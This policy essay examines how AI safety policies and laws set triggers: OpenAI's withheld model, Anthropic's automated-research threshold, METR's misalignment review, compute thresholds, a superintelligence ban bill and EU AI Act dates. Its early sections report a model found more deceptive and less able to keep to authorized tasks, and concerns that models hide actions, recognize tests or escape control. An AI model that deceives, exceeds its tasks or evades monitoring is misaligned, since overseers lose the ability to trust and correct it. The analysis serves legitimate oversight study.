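OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that a company can hold back even in a close race. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

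OpenAI didn't need a long-range forecast to make this decision, because its staff could examine a finished model before the public had access to it. The case is encouraging evidence that a company will accept a short delay, since OpenAI gave up a planned release while its competitors continued to launch models. It is weaker evidence that a company would accept a delay of a year or more, which an unsolved security problem might require.

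### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining when AI speeds up AI research enough to require stronger safeguards. It regards this threshold as especially important because faster research could bring all the other dangerous capabilities sooner.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy set a new threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress.

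In July, Anthropic also considered the case where AI tools make up for slowing progress from other sources, such as additional computing power. Overall progress would then stay constant even though the tools were having a dramatic effect. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of rapid self-reinforcing improvement.

Under version 3.4, a company's models cross the threshold if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to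 lead to still faster progress.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

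The measurement is too imprecise for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to show whether the danger has begun. METR's wider assessment gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which in Anthropic's example would mean anything from a 17-fold to a 729-fold improvement in a year.

The company's filings for its stock market listing show how quickly its position changed. On 26 October 2026, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

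The words "or expect" had therefore turned a state trigger into a forecast trigger. There is a good case for this, because benchmarks measure finished models and so reveal faster research only after it has happened. Anthropic also knows more about its next models than anyone else, and the forecast probably covers a fairly short horizon. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. As Zinner points out, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts of future models' performance but could not publish them because Anthropic had redacted that information.

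Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions, and its rules on rivals apply. A pause is not automatic. After the announcement, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

### METR's October review

Risk Reports are supposed to let outsiders judge whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate. METR tested this in October 2026 by examining the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review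 but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

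A method that would probably report low risk whether the risk was low or high has very little resolution. The reviewers could still reach a view because they had other reasons to think the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But that argument weakens as models become more capable, so even a correct judgement made in July could be out of date within months.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same difficulties. Models might be better at hiding their actions than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognize tests more often than researchers realize.

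Some researchers doubt that audits can do much until measurement improves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead, and worries that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature when companies do not state them in a form that anyone could verify. She argues that the underlying evidence should be public so that researchers can develop proper standards.

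Under version 3.4, outside reviewers of a full Risk Report receive a version with very few redactions, have about 30 days to comment, and can publish their disagreements if they protect confidential information. Outside review should help expose poor reasoning, but it cannot make up for the lack of a reliable test.

### Commitments that a company can revise

Critics of voluntary policies object that a commitment doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. The Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the choice of reviewers, but it can't veto changes to the policy.

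The timing of version 3.0 strengthens the objection. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. At those levels, a duty to pause would have been hardest to keep, and so most likely to change what the company did. If a commitment lasts only while it is easy to keep, it adds little to what the company would have done anyway.

Karnofsky had largely conceded this in the Carnegie Endowment paper. He did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulators to be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves. He defended voluntary policies as prototypes. Companies would find out which tests and safeguards worked, industry standards would follow, and governments could begin to turn the proven parts into law, perhaps from about 2026.

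Anthropic's policy was fairly successful as a prototype. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and the policy showed that companies could build classifiers against weapons misuse. Anthropic also learned, with fairly little loss, that thresholds were harder to define than it had expected. A prototype can be useful even if it fails, but anyone who relied on the original promise to pause needed it to hold when models became dangerous.

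Some freedom to revise is necessary. Without it, Anthropic would have been stuck with its first definition of automated research, which readers could interpret in two quite different ways. A revision can also make a threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. In May 2026, the company extended its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to cover catastrophes comparable to COVID-19, where it had previously covered only much larger ones. It also raised the ability a model needed to meet the threshold, from giving significant help to replacing scarce experts.

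A stronger policy could let the company correct its tests freely but require approval from an outside body before it weakens a safeguard or removes a duty to delay. A notice period would also help, because Anthropic promises only to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, which can leave outsiders no time to object.

Nine months after dropping its general duty to pause, Anthropic voluntarily stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This suggests that a pause was still possible under the weaker policy. But a company that holds back public releases can still use new models internally, and internal use is the main concern in both the automated research threshold and METR's review of misalignment.

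Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down, and he proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic gave competitive pressure as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone, and such a law would address that pressure, at least among the companies it covered. Legislators would still have to define the thresholds, and Anthropic changed its own definition of automated research twice in the five months after version 3.0.

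## Compute thresholds and capability definitions in law

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have mostly avoided the trouble Anthropic had in defining dangerous abilities. Their laws apply to a model once its developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train it. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set it at 10²⁶, ten times as many.

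### Why legislators chose training compute

A developer can estimate its training compute before it begins:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds of training

Suppose a company plans to train a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of their capacity. The run will total about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It will pass the EU's threshold after about two weeks but would need 145 days to pass California's. The company's lawyers can work this out from the hardware plan, without predicting what the model will be able to do.

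Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give two further reasons for using compute: it correlates with a model's capabilities and potential risks, and it is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI development. They cite Heim and Koessler's argument that a compute threshold works best as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Under the cost-loss rule, many false alarms are acceptable if the duties the filter triggers are light.

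A compute threshold is a state trigger, but legislators who set one are still making an unstated forecast that a given amount of compute will indicate roughly the same level of danger while the law is in force.

Compute is also harder for outsiders to observe than for developers. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public list of large models, and when a company discloses too little detail, Epoch may estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. A regulator that relied on such estimates would be indirectly measuring capability rather than compute, so it needs the company's own records.

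### What each threshold sets off

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, including with simulated attacks; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report before releasing a model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; larger companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
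| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, as amended | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Issued in October 2023; revoked in January 2025 |

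These thresholds mostly require developers to test, report and publish. None of them bans a model or orders a pause, which would be far more burdensome.

In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to belong to the class with "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold based on its benchmark results, number of users or other evidence. This lets the EU correct some misclassifications one model at a time.

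California's SB 53 has no such route, so a model below the compute threshold falls outside the law however capable it is. According to a California State Assembly analysis, this exclusion was one of the changes the bill's supporters made to narrow it in response to opponents' concerns.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

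President Biden's executive order set a compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, that was a thousand times lower than its threshold for other models. A specialised biological model might be dangerous at a much smaller scale than a general chatbot, so a single threshold would be too high for biological models or too low for the rest.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

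Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *g*^*t*

Anthropic's scaling policy assumed a threefold yearly gain in efficiency in its example of rapid progress. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Models with that ability could stay below California's threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's after about two years. The real rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities, but Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think software improvements are already driving fast progress.

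Developers also improve results with computation after training, by letting a model work on a problem for longer or make several attempts and choose the best. The EU and California count later training stages, such as fine-tuning, towards their thresholds, but not the computation a model uses to answer a question. The law would therefore treat two companies running identical models alike, even if one allowed a minute of reasoning per problem and the other a day.

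Training may also be taking a smaller share of the industry's computing power. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will use 40% of their AI compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. One of their sources expects the share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027. Another estimate is 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028, so even the present split is unclear.

Compute is likely to become a less reliable indicator more predictably than unemployment did for the Bank of England, because efficiency gains all increase the capability that a given amount of compute can produce. Models below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will become steadily more capable unless somebody lowers the threshold.

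### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

More models cross a fixed threshold each year because developers keep training larger ones. Kumar and Manning forecast how many. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and took the share used to train released models. They then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range for each year.

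| End of year | Above 10²⁵: median (90% range) | Above 10²⁶: median (90% range) | Above 10²⁷: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The forecast totals are cumulative. The median forecast is that about 22 models will cross the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. The forecast also becomes less precise with distance. The top of the range for the total is twice the bottom in 2025 and three times the bottom in 2028. A regulator that hired staff for the median 2028 total of 165 models could have nearly twice as many to oversee.

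The early counts fit the forecast well. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, against a forecast of 23. By April 2025 it had found about 30, and two above 10²⁶. The median forecast implies 29 and two by then, if models arrived at an even pace through the year. An undated Epoch AI page gives a count of 33 above 10²⁵. These comparisons test the forecast only a few months ahead, and Kumar and Manning had already used the actual size of the largest 2024 model as an input.

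They also tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90% ranges. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold, but it is weaker than that because they built the model using data from the same years. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs were a stricter test, since each used only data from before the forecast began.

The law could cover more or fewer models than these figures. It could cover more because Kumar and Manning's database leaves out less prominent models, and because other companies may take on duties when they modify a large model. It could cover fewer because some models are available only in China, and EU law may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose AI. The forecast also leaves out models that a company trains and uses only internally. For California, the number of companies also matters,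 because a developer needs one safety framework however many models it has.

### Thresholds that move with the largest model

Regulators could avoid a growing count of covered models by tying the compute threshold to the largest model so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would check every three months how much compute was used to train the largest existing model. Any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that compute would face extra duties.

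A rule covering models trained with at least one-tenth of the largest model's compute is forecast to catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Requiring about a third of the largest model's compute would catch six to eight, and requiring about a thirtieth would catch 20 to 24. The workload is stable on average but could vary a good deal, as the 90% range for the one-tenth rule in 2028 runs from 7 to 35. Epoch AI's database uses a simpler moving definition, which counts a model as "frontier" if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it came out.

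A moving threshold can exempt a model even though the model has not become any safer. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so the one-tenth rule applies from 5 × 10²⁵. A year later, a rival trains a model with four times as much compute, which raises the threshold to 2 × 10²⁶. A new model trained with 10²⁶ operations is now exempt. But if algorithms have become three times as efficient, it is probably more capable than a model trained a year earlier with half as much compute, which the rule covered at the time.

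Kumar and Manning say that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the largest. If the main worry is that the newest models may have abilities nobody has seen before, a moving threshold tracks that risk well. If the worry is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the arrival of larger models does not make that ability harmless. Better defences might make it less dangerous, but the size of the largest model does not show whether anyone has built them.

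Developers would also find a moving threshold harder to plan around. A company can calculate its own training compute in advance, but its duties would depend on a rival's largest model, and companies often keep the size of their models secret. Regulators would have to collect those figures and publish the threshold before each period began.

### Powers to amend the threshold

Epoch AI concludes from its forecast that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. The rules differ in who can raise the thresholds.

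| Rule | Who can change the threshold | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block a change within three months, or six if either extends the period |
| SB 53 | The California legislature, after yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology | A new law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | The Energy Secretary proposes a new definition | Congress |
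| Executive Order 14110 | The Commerce Secretary | None |

The EU's arrangement is the most practical of those in force. The AI Act expressly allows the Commission to raise or lower the threshold in response to better algorithms and more efficient hardware, though elected bodies can still block a change.

An earlier version of California's bill would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Its supporters replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. If legislators acted on them that year, an ordinary bill would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. At the doubling time METR measured in 2026, the task time horizons of AI models would grow about tenfold between those dates.

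The recommendations at least give legislators regular evidence. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, he wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

The Senate bill starts from the same 10²⁶ figure, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, still listed the bill as proposed in February 2026. Under the executive order, the Commerce Secretary could have changed the threshold without Congress, but a new president could revoke the whole order on his first day, as Donald Trump did.

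Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on what it wants to cover. To cover about as many models at the end of 2028 as it did at the end of 2024, the EU would have to raise its threshold a hundredfold, to 10²⁷, on Kumar and Manning's median forecast. To keep covering the same level of ability over that period, it would have to lower the threshold to about 10²³ if efficiency tripled every year. The two figures differ by a factor of about 8,000.

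Officials can therefore keep the number of models manageable or keep the level of ability constant, but probably not both. A law that does not rank these aims leaves the Commission or the legislature to decide under pressure from developers, who will generally prefer a higher threshold.

### Adding a revenue test

California added a second test, based on developers' yearly revenue, to limit how many companies face the heavier duties. It first proposed a threshold of $100 million, then raised it to $500 million. New York's legislature originally set a threshold of $100 million in spending on training compute, but its amended law uses a revenue test like California's.

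Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts and is a fairly good measure of who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid California's heavier duties until its sales grew. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, even fast growth would not count until the following year.

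A revenue test also doesn't address the fall in compute needed for a given ability. It excludes smaller companies from the group above the compute threshold, but cannot add a capable model that falls below it. In the EU, the Commission can add such models individually, but it has to notice them first.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which defines its trigger by capability. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison and that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled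 Congress.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed while the sponsors were preparing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti describes the bill they introduced as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The change would exempt a system that only matches human ability, unless it could also plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

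The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

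Unlike compute thresholds, capability definitions do not become outdated when developers need less compute to produce the same ability. If a developer produces a dangerous ability with a hundredth of the compute, a ban on models with that ability still applies, but it is difficult to decide whether a model has it.

Reason objects that the ban would catch systems already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they wrote that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of banned traits. Reason also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

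Evidence from AI companies supports the objection. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that 26% counts as automation, while a defence lawyer could reply that people still did or closely supervised the other 74%.

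"Greatly accelerate" is just as open to dispute, because the bill doesn't attach a number to it. Experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold for automated research, even though that threshold is defined as a doubling of the rate of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought, based on METR's assessment, that the company had reached it. Anthropic had told investors earlier that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The bill's ban on deception is broader still. Taken literally, it would cover most chatbots, because they can mislead people if instructed to.

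Casar said at the bill's launch that it would not pause all AI systems, and he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. This does not answer the objection, because the pause on advanced development is separate from the ban on precursor traits. A better reply is that, according to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing its ability to hack into computers. Removing its ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that ability relies on the same programming skill that makes the model useful for other work.

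The sponsors may also be willing to ban some existing systems, since they cited the abilities of current models as a reason for the bill. If so, the definition works as intended, but the law would ban those systems immediately, with no warning period before the trigger takes effect. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

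The wording matters even if this bill fails. Reason reports that in November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

Timing is another weakness of a ban based only on capability. A developer can calculate a model's compute before training, but it may not discover a banned trait until it tests the finished model. By then the developer already possesses an illegal system, which gives it a reason not to test thoroughly. Legislators could reduce that problem by using compute to decide which models a developer must test, and the test results to decide which safeguards it must add. They would also need to let a developer report a dangerous result and secure the model without being prosecuted for building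 it.

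## Start dates, expiry dates and review dates in AI law

An AI law uses thresholds to set which systems it covers, and dates to set when duties begin, when officials must re-examine them and, in some laws, when they end. Start dates and expiry dates both rest on implicit forecasts, but an expiry date usually needs a longer one, of how many years a rule will stay useful.

### The EU's missed start date

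The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but *Responsibilities of the European Commission* (2024), a chart of the Act's deadlines, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date for its provisions. The main duties on "high-risk" AI were due to begin that day for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and border control, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I).

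Legislators expected European standards bodies to work out the details in technical standards, and a company that followed those standards could presume that it was complying with the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) says that the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, which would have given companies about 16 months to apply them. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

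Other preparations were late too. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to give companies guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but it missed that deadline, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Several member states had also not yet named the bodies that would enforce the rules.

The start date therefore depended on forecasts that several committees and governments would finish their work on time. If any of them was late, companies would face duties without the means to meet them. Colorado had similar trouble with its AI law. In August 2025, after legislators failed to agree on amendments, the state moved the start from February to June 2026.

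### The Commission's proposal for a backstop date

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the fixed start with a condition. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes how it would have worked. The Commission would confirm that standards or other compliance tools were available, and the duties would begin after a notice period. If confirmation came too late or never came, they would begin on a backstop date anyway:

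start date = the earlier of (confirmation date + notice period) and the backstop date

The notice period was six months for Annex III systems, with a backstop of 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems it was 12 months, with a backstop of 2 August 2028.

The table compares four ways of setting the start for Annex III systems.

| Commission confirms the tools are ready | Original fixed date | Condition alone | Condition with backstop | Later fixed date |
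|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | August 2026 | June 2027 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| December 2027 | August 2026 | June 2028 | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| Never | August 2026 | Never | December 2027 | December 2027 |

If the start date had depended only on a condition, it would have moved automatically when standards were late, as the Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold adjusted to a slow recovery. But companies help to write technical standards, and those that wanted the duties to start later would have had a reason to slow the work. The Commission, which was late with its own guidelines, would also have controlled the confirmation that the condition was met. A backstop date limits how much anyone can gain by stalling.

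However, it doesn't ensure that the tools will be ready. If the standards were still missing in December 2027, legislators would have to choose, as in 2026, between letting the duties begin without them and postponing again.

### Why the EU chose fixed dates

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both rejected the condition and kept the dates. Parliament did so for predictability and legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the governments' comments in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark agreed, but also wanted guidance at least six months before the rules applied.

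Businesses disagreed about how to set the start date. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted the start tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place.

Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation's stated reasons are that standards and guidance were late and national authorities were created slowly, which together threatened to raise the cost of compliance. The regulation took effect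 on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

The new fixed dates are the same as the Commission's backstops, so legislators gave up any chance of an earlier start in return for certainty. They probably gave up little, since Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* had reported signs in late 2025 that the full standards might not be ready before December 2026, and most were still unfinished in October 2026. The conditional version might also have given companies only six months' notice, whereas they now have at least 16 months.

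Under the law, the Commission should have its support measures ready "in due time", but the start date no longer depends on them. Guidance on how to monitor systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. Denmark wanted six months' notice.

The official reasons for moving the dates all concern readiness, not how much harm high-risk systems might do in the extra 16 months. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the new timeline to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but that it did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical. In the cost-loss rule, the savings figure estimates the cost of acting but not the loss that acting would prevent.

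Critics attacked the delay from opposite directions. Agustín Reyna, head of the consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews (2025) that the Commission's proposals amounted to deregulation for the benefit of large technology companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. A later start suits a sound rule that comes too early, but companies will face the same problem in 2027 if the rule itself is wrong.

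### Lasting effects of a postponement

Moving a start date can exempt some systems for good. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the 2026 amendments, a company that has sold one unit before that date can keep selling new units of the same model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, while an identical tool launched a month later would have to comply. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they were already on the market when the duties began.

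Companies often update their AI products, so the exemption will probably lapse for many of them. But the rule gives companies a reason to launch products before the deadline and to avoid improvements that might count as significant.

A postponement also makes the next date less believable. Suppose preparing now, without standards, costs a company 10, rushing at the last minute costs 12, and preparing later with standards in hand costs 5. A company that is certain of the date prepares now. If it sees a 40% chance of another delay, waiting costs 9.2 on average, so it waits. If many companies wait, the industry will be largely unprepared, which gives legislators a stronger case for delaying again.

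The law firm William Fry advised clients in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) to keep preparing for August 2026 because nobody knew whether the delay would pass. Clients who followed this advice may have spent more than those who ignored it.

Some dates are compromises more than forecasts. The Commission and the Council proposed giving existing generative AI systems six extra months to start marking their output as AI-generated. Parliament's committees proposed three months, and the final law gives four.

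### The EU's review clause

The AI Act has no general expiry date, but its review clause, *Article 112*, requires the European Commission to check once a year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also consider wider changes, such as adding new areas to the high-risk list. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029.

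The European Commission published the first yearly check on 20 May 2026, as the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It had consulted member states and examined 3,791 reported AI incidents. Almost half of these fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved closer analysis. But the data stopped at the end of May 2025, so even the newest incidents were almost a year old when the report came out, which is a long time at the recent pace of AI progress.

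Most member states that responded saw no need to change either list, largely because it was too early to tell. Enforcement of the bans had not begun, and the high-risk duties did not yet apply. Postponing a rule therefore delays the evidence needed to review it. In 2026 the EU moved the start dates but not the review dates, so the wider review is now due on the day the Annex I duties begin, when the Annex III duties will have applied for only eight months.

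The report did identify one likely gap in the Act, which did not ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The EU banned both in the July 2026 law, with effect from 2 December. However, governments were already discussing Spain's proposal for such a ban in February, three months before the report appeared. Legislators added the ban to a law on another subject that happened to be moving through Parliament, and the EU still took about ten months to get from the proposal to a rule in force.

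The review clause does not require legislators to act on the findings. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects, but changing the list of banned practices requires new legislation.

### The proposed ten-year ban on US state AI laws

In the United States, the main dispute over dates has been about how long to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The ban exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology.

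Under the Senate's version, states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund, mainly for broadband, would have had to hold off enforcing such laws. In late June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to cut the period to five years and to exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought this condition would let companies challenge almost any of them. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

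Supporters argued that dozens of conflicting state laws would slow American companies, especially small ones, and that Congress needed time to write a national standard. A long ban would also let companies plan investments without guessing what each state might do. Ten years is the usual period for budget estimates in Congress, so the ban's length may reflect budget procedure more than any view of how AI would develop.

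Opponents of the ten-year ban on state AI laws focused on how little anyone could know about that period. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He also objected that the ban would block state action without providing a national policy to replace it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the budget bill, said she had not known about the provision and would have opposed it because nobody knew what AI could do in ten years. Forty state attorneys general also objected.

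The House version would have barred California from enforcing SB 53, and New York from enforcing its RAISE Act, until 2035. In the first year and a half of the ban, AI models would have gone from completing tasks that take people an hour or two to completing some that take more than a day.

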